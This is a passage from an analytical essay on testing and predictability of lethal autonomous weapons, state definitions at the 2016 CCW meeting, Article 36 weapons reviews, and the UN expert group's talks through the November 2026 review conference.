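| Each fix or feature can change behaviour | Applies to every new version | Applies |
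| No military can afford the repeated tests | Depends on how often versions change | Applies with more force |
| Each thing learned can change behaviour | Applies in training, before the tests | Applies during use |
| Retesting is impossible | Does not apply | Applies if learning never pauses |

The argument is weakest where it makes a general claim about cost. Armed forces do retest software, and the Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomy in weapons required testers to check, after a change, that critical safety features had not degraded. The usual method is regression testing, which means rerunning earlier tests. Computers can do much of this cheaply, but it mainly detects whether the change has broken something that used to work. Someone has to devise new tests to find new kinds of mistakes.

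The claim that retesting is impossible holds if the weapon never stops learning, because it will have changed by the time the testers finish. An army can avoid this by having its weapons record data on missions and doing the learning at home, where engineers can test each new version before anyone uses it. The weapon is then a frozen system that is updated often. It can't adapt during a battle, and an enemy who finds a trick that works against it can keep using that trick until the next version arrives.

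Another approach is to restrict what the learning can change. One speaker at the ICRC's meeting suggested letting a system learn in some functions while strictly limiting it in others, either by programming it to do anything except x, y and z or by building physical limits into the hardware. The speaker added that a ground robot with strict limits on what it attacks, but complete freedom in how it gets there, could still do damage by driving through a village. Someone has to include the village in the list of exceptions, so the method is vulnerable to the missing requirements that Ansell had warned about.

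Wallach's verdict is therefore convincing for weapons that keep changing how they select and attack targets, but much less so for a drone that learns how its own motors wear. He also thought that learning was essential if autonomous systems were to show "even a modest degree of situational awareness". Freezing the program after it has learned and before it is tested largely reconciles this need with testing, but leaves open how much testing each version needs.

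### What a clean test record can show

Most software cannot be tested exhaustively, but a sample of trials can still put an upper limit on the failure rate. None of the experts worked through the numbers, so the following example is only an illustration. Suppose a weapon makes a wrong attack with probability *p* in each trial. The chance of no errors in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Testers conventionally rule out any value of *p* that would make an error-free result less than 5 per cent likely. Setting (1 − *p*)^*n* equal to 0.05 gives the limit, *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

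To show with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, the testers therefore need about 3,000 trials with no failures, or about 4,750 with one failure. Even 3,000 trials with no failures would be consistent with an average of up to about five wrong attacks if an army used the weapon 5,000 times.

At 20 trials a day, 3,000 trials take 150 days. If engineers change the software on the last day, all 3,000 results apply to the old version. The engineers may have good reason to think the change was minor, but their confidence then comes from that judgment instead of the formula. The judgment is harder with a learned program, because retraining changes many internal numbers at once. A network retrained to recognise vehicles in snow may become worse at recognising them in sand. If a new version comes out every month, the team cannot finish 3,000 live trials on one version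 before the next replaces it. For a weapon that learns after every mission, the count restarts each time.

The limit can also fail when the software hasn't changed, because it applies to the mix of conditions in the trials. Suppose that all 3,000 trials went well but only 30 took place in snow. The failure rate for the whole mix is below 1 in 1,000, but for snow alone the testers can say only that it is below about 3/30, or 1 in 10. An army using the weapon in a winter campaign has to plan with the second figure. The enemy will also look for the conditions that cause failures and create more of them.

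The trials also have to be independent, and 3,000 passes over the same parked lorry at noon are closer to one trial than to 3,000.

### Testing methods and trained operators

Engineers distinguish verification from validation. Verification checks that a system meets its specification, while validation checks that the specification suits the real use, so only validation can catch a requirement missing from the specification.

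One method of verification is formal proof, which shows mathematically that a program satisfies a stated property in every case, including untested ones. It works well for a rule such as "never release a weapon outside these coordinates", if the navigation data are right, but badly for "attack only tanks", because nobody can state mathematically everything that makes an image a picture of a tank. AI can now write many proofs that once took specialists months, but this does not provide the mathematical definition of a tank that such a proof would need.

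According to Wareham, Russell told the 2015 meeting that people should be able to examine software or hardware and decide whether it allows for meaningful human control. He was right for some purposes, even about learned programs. An inspector may be able to confirm that the software waits for a person's approval before firing, but would learn very little from reading the millions of numbers that determine what the program recommends.

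Simulation can shorten the 150 days, since a computer can run 3,000 trials very quickly and include as much snow as the testers like. However, the resulting limit applies only to the simulated world. If the simulated snow lacks some feature of real snow that confuses the recogniser, even a million runs without an error will not reveal the problem. Live trials include that feature, but they are slow, costly and sometimes too dangerous to run. Testers therefore usually combine the two, using live trials partly to check the simulator.

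None of these methods tests a whole autonomous weapon in a complex environment. In later work for SIPRI, Boulanin wrote that a reliable way to test the most complex autonomous systems "is still to be found". He wanted testers to assess both a weapon's performance and the risk of losing control of it through a system failure, a cyber attack or an unforeseen reaction by the system. A speaker at the ICRC's meeting thought reliability was easier to assess for a single function than for the whole system. Testing single functions is useful, but it misses the interactions between parts that worried Borrie and Perrow.

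Martin Hagström, an engineer at the Swedish Defence Research Agency, spoke on testing at the 2016 CCW meeting. In Wareham's summary, he said that fielding complex autonomous weapons would require reliable software and suitable doctrines, manuals and training programmes. He explained his reasoning more fully at a SIPRI side event in Geneva in April 2018, which Digital Watch's *Article 36 reviews and emerging technologies* (2018) reported. He said that an autonomous system works only within its "design space", the conditions its makers intended it for, and soon becomes unpredictable outside them. In his view, perfect predictability is impossible, and nobody can realistically control for every design space. He still considered extensive testing important, because a state should at least understand what the weapon might do and put competent people in charge of it.

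Hagström and Wallach agreed about the limits of testing, but Wallach wanted a broad prohibition, while Hagström wanted trained operators to use the weapon only in conditions where it works. Hagström's approach requires operators to recognize those conditions. Designers who write rules by hand can often list the conditions they assumed, but where a learned program works depends on its training data in ways that even its designers may not know, and the program may give confident answers whether or not it is working properly. If the weapon also learned in use, it would no longer behave as it did when the operators trained on it.

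Christopher Ford, a US Army lieutenant colonel who taught at the Naval War College, recommended questions for the lawyers who have to approve a new weapon to ask about its autonomy and how its makers had tested it. The ICRC's meeting had raised two that any such list would need: how the testers measured reliability and predictability, and what level of each is necessary. One speaker there said that even civilian engineers had no standards for testing autonomous systems, and no agreement on how to measure performance or how much failure to tolerate. Civilian standards have appeared since, such as UL 4600 for self-driving vehicles in 2020, but it calls for the maker to argue that the vehicle is acceptably safe and does not set one pass mark for everybody.

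Governments did not specify how reliable a weapon must be to pass a test either. In 2015 Switzerland said that states should provide the technical means to test an autonomous weapon adequately, and should not field it if it failed to act predictably and lawfully. In 2016 the United States wanted reviewers to ensure that such weapons were "sufficiently predictable and reliable", and Israel named reliability and predictability as the goal of a review. Sierra Leone went further, saying that nobody should deploy these weapons without being "absolutely sure" of a certain degree of reliability. No finite number of trials can provide that certainty. Testers could meet the "sufficiently" standard, but only after somebody has decided how many wrong attacks are acceptable. A rate of 1 in 1,000 might be tolerable for a weapon that hunts missiles over open sea but not for one that hunts people in a town.

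At the ICRC's meeting, a participant asked how testers could assess predictability realistically. A speaker answered with the example of the battle of Fallujah in 2004, where US Marines had a split second to tell fighters from civilians. The speaker said it might never be possible to predict how a machine would handle that, but a machine could wait longer than a soldier for signs of hostility before attacking. Testers can check whether it waits, even if they cannot predict every judgment it will make afterwards.

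## Effects on definitions, weapons reviews and later talks

Diplomats built their own arguments on the experts' points that machines may adapt, may act in ways their owners don't expect, and are hard to test. On 12 April 2016, in the discussion after Wallach's talk, ten states said what they thought LAWS were, and several described machines so advanced that no army yet had one.

### Definitions that excluded existing weapons

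The United Kingdom's definition was the most demanding. According to Wareham, British diplomats said that a fully autonomous lethal weapon would understand what a commander intends "and perhaps more importantly why". It would also have a sophisticated perception of its surroundings and decide for itself whether to take or abort an action, without oversight from any human who might be present. France described a system that moves over land or sea without help, selects and attacks targets, and adapts to an unpredictable environment while carrying out a mission set by humans. Italy's definition required adaptation to changing environments "regardless of pre-programming". Switzerland defined LAWS by function rather than intelligence, as weapons able to carry out tasks governed by IHL, partly or fully replacing a human in the use of force.

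The Harpy, the Israeli munition that patrols an area and dives on radars, shows how much depended on the choice.

| State | What makes a weapon a LAWS | A Harpy sent to search for radars |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | It understands a commander's intent and acts on it without oversight | Excluded |
| Italy | It adapts regardless of pre-programming | Excluded |
| France | It moves, selects and attacks unaided, and adapts to an unpredictable environment | Probably excluded, because it adapts very little |
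| Switzerland | It takes over tasks governed by IHL, even in part | Included |

A government that used the British, Italian or French definition could truthfully say that LAWS did not exist, keep its missile defences and loitering munitions, and treat a ban as a question about the future. Switzerland and the United States also said that LAWS did not exist, although their wording was much broader. The Pentagon's 2012 directive defines an autonomous weapon much as Scharre did, so a Harpy searching for targets counts as one. The American delegation avoided this problem by treating "potential LAWS" as something further, which it did not define.

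France added that a LAWS "won't be entirely predictable", and the United Kingdom said that the outcome "could be unpredictable". These forecasts agree with Wallach's. But if unpredictability were part of the definition, a state that tested a weapon and found it predictable could say that it was not a LAWS, even if it killed people whom no human had chosen. The similar language does not prove that Wallach persuaded anyone, since France had already submitted a paper before the meeting.

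India declined to offer a definition and called the others "self-serving", because they sought to "prohibit or whitewash" the weapons. The charge applies to both sides, since a broad definition helps a state that wants a ban and a narrow one protects a state's existing weapons. In *What we talk about when we talk about autonomous weapons* (2016), Ray Acheson, who wrote for the disarmament programme of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, criticised only the narrow definitions. Acheson suspected some delegations of seeking definitions so futuristic that they would never affect any weapon those states might develop. Acheson offered no direct evidence of this motive, but the Harpy example shows that the definitions would have had this effect.

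The British gave two reasons for their position. They said that "existing highly automated weapons" should not be part of the discussion, and they thought it premature to prohibit a kind of weapon that states had not managed to define. The first reason is sensible, since no navy would accept a treaty that took away its ships' defences against missiles. But a treaty can exempt those defences directly, as Suchman did, without limiting its rules to weapons that understand a commander's reasons. Gro Nystuen, a Norwegian speaker on the same panel as Wallach, had already answered the second reason. She said that negotiators usually settle the definition of a weapon at the end of treaty talks, and that treaties do not exhaustively define every category they regulate.

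No weapon came close to meeting the British threshold in 2016. Current AI models often work out the purpose behind an instruction, so a weapon that does something similar is now plausible. But a government could still deny that any particular machine has the "precise understanding" the definition requires.

### Who checks a new weapon?

States that opposed a ban often pointed to legal reviews of new weapons as an existing safeguard. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions obliges a state party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Each state reviews its own weapons and does not have to publish the results, and no outside body checks them. The United States and Israel are not parties to the protocol but review their weapons anyway.

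Weapons reviews are where predictability and reliability entered official positions most directly. Switzerland asked for predictable behaviour in 2015, a year before Wallach spoke, and the United States and Israel made predictability and reliability aims of the review in 2016.

In a 2015 study for SIPRI, Boulanin examined why autonomous weapons are hard to review. Reviewers have to foresee how complicated software will behave, which takes technical expertise and expensive tests that many states lack. The division of labour between lawyer and commander also changes. When lawyers review an ordinary artillery shell, they ask whether gunners can aim it accurately enough and whether it causes needless suffering. The commander checks on the day whether there is a clinic beside the target. If a weapon selects its own targets, part of the commander's decision depends on software that lawyers may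 have approved years earlier, after trials in another climate. The lawyers therefore need to know how the software performs in a much wider range of situations.

Article 36 applies to "new" weapons, so updates also raise the question of when a changed weapon counts as new. Lawyers generally accept that a significant modification calls for another review. A weapon with a retrained target recogniser may have the same casing, explosive and engine as the old version but attack different things. If a ministry treats retraining as routine maintenance, its lawyers may never see the most important change. If a weapon learns after deployment, there is no clear time to hold the second review.

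At the 2016 meeting, China saw some value in weapons reviews but pointed to "deficiencies" in relying on "unilateral self-discipline mechanisms". Brazil agreed, and added that Additional Protocol I seems to have been written about the actions of human beings. India observed that not all states conduct reviews, and asked those that do how often they had rejected a weapon. This was a good question, but the number alone would not settle much, because a ministry's lawyers may never reject a weapon either because they are reluctant to object or because they get bad designs changed early.

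Accounts of the meeting differ on how many states shared these doubts. In Just Security's *The International Discussion Continues* (2016), Ford and his co-author wrote that every state that addressed reviews, except China and India, endorsed them as critical. Wareham also recorded Brazil's agreement with China, and a statement from Zambia that reviews were not sufficient and a ban must be "on the table". Ford had spoken in favour of better reviews and Wareham was campaigning for a ban, so each had some reason to notice different speeches. Both accounts show that most of the states with large arms industries supported reviews.

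The Netherlands proposed a guide to best practice on weapons reviews. This would address India's complaint that some states conduct no reviews, but not China's complaint, because each state would still judge its own weapons.

### Human control or human judgment

Richard Moyes worked for a British organisation that is itself called Article 36, after the treaty provision. He proposed defining LAWS as weapons "with elements of autonomy operating without meaningful human control", and listed what such control requires. Acheson gives the list as follows:

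1. The technology is predictable, reliable and transparent.
2. Users have accurate information about the outcome they want, the technology and the context.
3. People exercise judgment and act in time, and can intervene in time.
4. Somebody is accountable to a certain standard.

Moyes had developed the idea with Heather Roff, who had surveyed existing weapons for the delegates the day before. They included the technology because, in their view, control means more than pressing a button. A commander who cannot foresee what a weapon will do controls only when it is launched. The Patriot operator who approved the shot at the British Tornado had a formal veto but very little control.

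The list includes other elements because predictable technology does not guarantee control, as the example of the mine shows. Moyes's organisation also conceded that the elements do not specify how much control is enough. Pakistan similarly called meaningful human control an approach that did not meet the problem's technological, legal and moral requirements.

The United States preferred "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase from its 2012 directive. Acheson reported that the American delegation said there was no "one size fits all" standard and that policy had to be flexible. The case for this is clearest with missile defence. Nobody can approve each interception when twenty rockets arrive within a minute, but a person can judge whether to switch on automatic fire, given what else is flying nearby, without controlling each shot. A requirement for human control over every attack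 would either rule out the system or need an exception for it.

Acheson objected that the American delegation did not say where the limits lay. If a commander's decision to switch on a missile defence for ten minutes counts as appropriate judgment, a decision to send a drone over a province for a day might count too. Meaningful human control has a similar weakness, because "meaningful" is no more precise than "appropriate". But its advocates wanted control over each attack, which puts some limit on how much a single decision can cover. According to Just Security, most states at the meeting used the phrase, but they had no agreed definition of it.

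The recommendations that states adopted on 15 April contained a compromise between the two sides. Wareham quotes the passage, which affirms the "critical importance" of views on "appropriate human involvement with regard to lethal force". Biontino called this a "rapprochement" between control and judgment. He took "appropriate" from the American phrase and replaced "control" and "judgment" with "involvement", which is weaker because even a person who merely receives a report of an attack is in some sense involved in it. The states also affirmed only the importance of views on the subject, so they did not commit themselves to keeping anybody involved.

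The same document recommended that the coming review conference consider setting up a formal Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which would identify the characteristics of LAWS and develop a working definition. Wareham's summary lists the group's other topics as international law, ethics, regional and global security, the threshold for armed conflict, arms races, proliferation and cyber operations. The list does not include predictability, machine learning or testing, though the group could still address them under humanitarian law or the characteristics of LAWS.

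The timing limits how much of this can be credited to the experts. Biontino had his draft handed out on Tuesday morning and said that all its elements came from the previous year's discussions and Monday's. That is a documented link to the 2015 panels and to the speakers who mapped existing autonomy. But Wallach, Jenks and Suchman spoke after delegates had received the draft, and Moyes spoke that afternoon, so these four could have affected only the changes that delegates made between then and Friday.

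### The formal talks since 2017

States set up the GGE at their review conference in December 2016. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, they meant it to build on the earlier expert meetings, so the link between the two processes as a whole is documented. Links between particular talks and later wording are much harder to establish.

The group first met in November 2017. Two years later, states endorsed eleven guiding principles. Under these principles, humans remain responsible for decisions on the use of weapons, and risk assessment should be part of the whole cycle of design, testing and deployment. The principles also restated the duty to review new weapons but set no standard of predictability.

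In August 2019 the ICRC pressed that point in working paper WP.7, on the technical aspects of human control, arguing that machine learning makes a weapon's behaviour harder to foresee and therefore harder to control. In May 2021 it recommended that states prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects their users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. Because this test concerns effects, a weapon does not count as predictable merely because its mechanism is simple. The position resembles Wallach's, but the ICRC could have drawn it from other sources, including its own expert meetings in 2014 and 2016, the second of which had Roff and Moyes among its speakers.

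In 2023 the GGE agreed that states should, where necessary, restrict an autonomous weapon's targets and the duration, area and scale of its operation. CNAS had proposed most of these limits in 2015. Several others, including the ICRC, had also proposed them before the GGE's agreement, so the source cannot be identified from the resemblance alone.

In November 2023 states told the GGE to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The Dutch chair did this through a "rolling text", which he revised after each round of talks. *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (Automated Decision Research, 2026) reports that Brazil, speaking for 42 countries, called the text a sufficient basis for negotiations in September 2025, and that more than 70 countries took that view a year later. Automated Decision Research belongs to the campaign for a treaty, but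 the 2025 figure comes from the countries' public joint statement.

The GGE adopted its final report on 4 September 2026. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), by the international lawyer Aurel Sari in EJIL: Talk!, examines the report's description of LAWS. Under that description, a LAWS is "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target, causing loss of life, without intervention by a human operator. A machine no longer needs to understand intentions, adapt to its surroundings or behave unpredictably to count as a LAWS. The Harpy therefore seems to qualify when it searches for a radar with a crew inside. The delegates who denied in 2016 that LAWS existed had known about the Harpy for years.

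The new description adopts the approach based on critical functions, which Jenks had defended in 2016. The approach cannot be credited to him, because the ICRC and the Pentagon had used similar wording before him. On one point the description is closer to Suchman's position. It covers any system "capable of" selecting and engaging targets without intervention, so a munition with a switch between human approval and independent attack would probably count as a LAWS in either setting.

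Sari was mainly concerned about networks. In December 2025, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) had still required a "functionally integrated combination". He argued that under this wording, a weather station that sends data to a missile battery would not be part of the weapon, because the battery can fire without it. The chair said that the looser phrase "operating together" meant the same thing, but Sari doubted it. Sensors, analysis software and launchers in a modern network can change roles from one attack to the next, so nobody may be able to say in advance which of them make up the weapon. A state might then have to review a sensor under Article 36 merely because it could feed data to an autonomous weapon.

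This resembles the distributed autonomy that Omicini described to delegates in 2015. The 2026 wording covers several drones that share an attack more easily than a definition written for one machine would. Sari does not trace the wording to Omicini, and the spread of military networks since 2015 is enough to explain it.

Predictability gained less acceptance. Rain Liivoja, a legal scholar at the University of Queensland, found that within the GGE the word changed from a technical description into a proposed standard (abstract in Legal Theory Blog, *Liivoja on Predictability in the Governance of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, 2026). States repeatedly considered requiring weapons to be "adequately predictable" but never agreed to do so, and national policies on military AI largely avoid the term.

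Liivoja saw two arguments for such a standard: it has a basis in existing humanitarian law, and engineers can assess it. He also listed four arguments against it: it is vague, its criteria are hard to fix in advance, it overlaps with reliability and explainability, and being unpredictable to an enemy has military value. The last objection is weaker than it sounds, because a weapon can be predictable to its own commander and still surprise an enemy who doesn't have its software or its orders. The vagueness is a bigger problem, and Liivoja concluded that a future agreement should spell out what predictability requires instead of just using the word. Reviewers in 2016 had no such explanation when they asked for weapons that were "sufficiently" predictable.

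The South Korean weekly 한겨레21 reported in *'인간 통제' 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026) that phrases on human control and protection had also dropped out of the UN text after three years of talks. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch complained that the report did not fully reflect the progress states had made, but still considered it a sufficient foundation for negotiating a treaty. Before the final session, the ICRC (2026) had urged states not to weaken the description of LAWS or the draft's prohibitions. According to its own summary of the paper, it also asked them to add a ban on autonomous weapons that target humans directly and a rule limiting all others to targets that are military by nature.

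The CCW's review conference in Geneva, which ended on 21 November 2026, had to decide whether to open negotiations. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiating a set of rules, and a clear majority backed a binding protocol by 2028. But the convention's parties decide by consensus, so any one of them could block a decision. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text changed during the last night. At about two in the morning, it still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the mention of prohibitions and restrictions was gone.

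Magnus Løvold, who works for a group that wants a treaty, called the result non-committal. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called it a "significant achievement", according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), while conceding that one could see the glass as half empty. States have until 2028 to elaborate the instrument and have not settled whether it will be binding. In the closing session of April 2016, a Russian representative had warned that Russia might withdraw from the consensus if the GGE became more than a place for discussion, Just Security reported.
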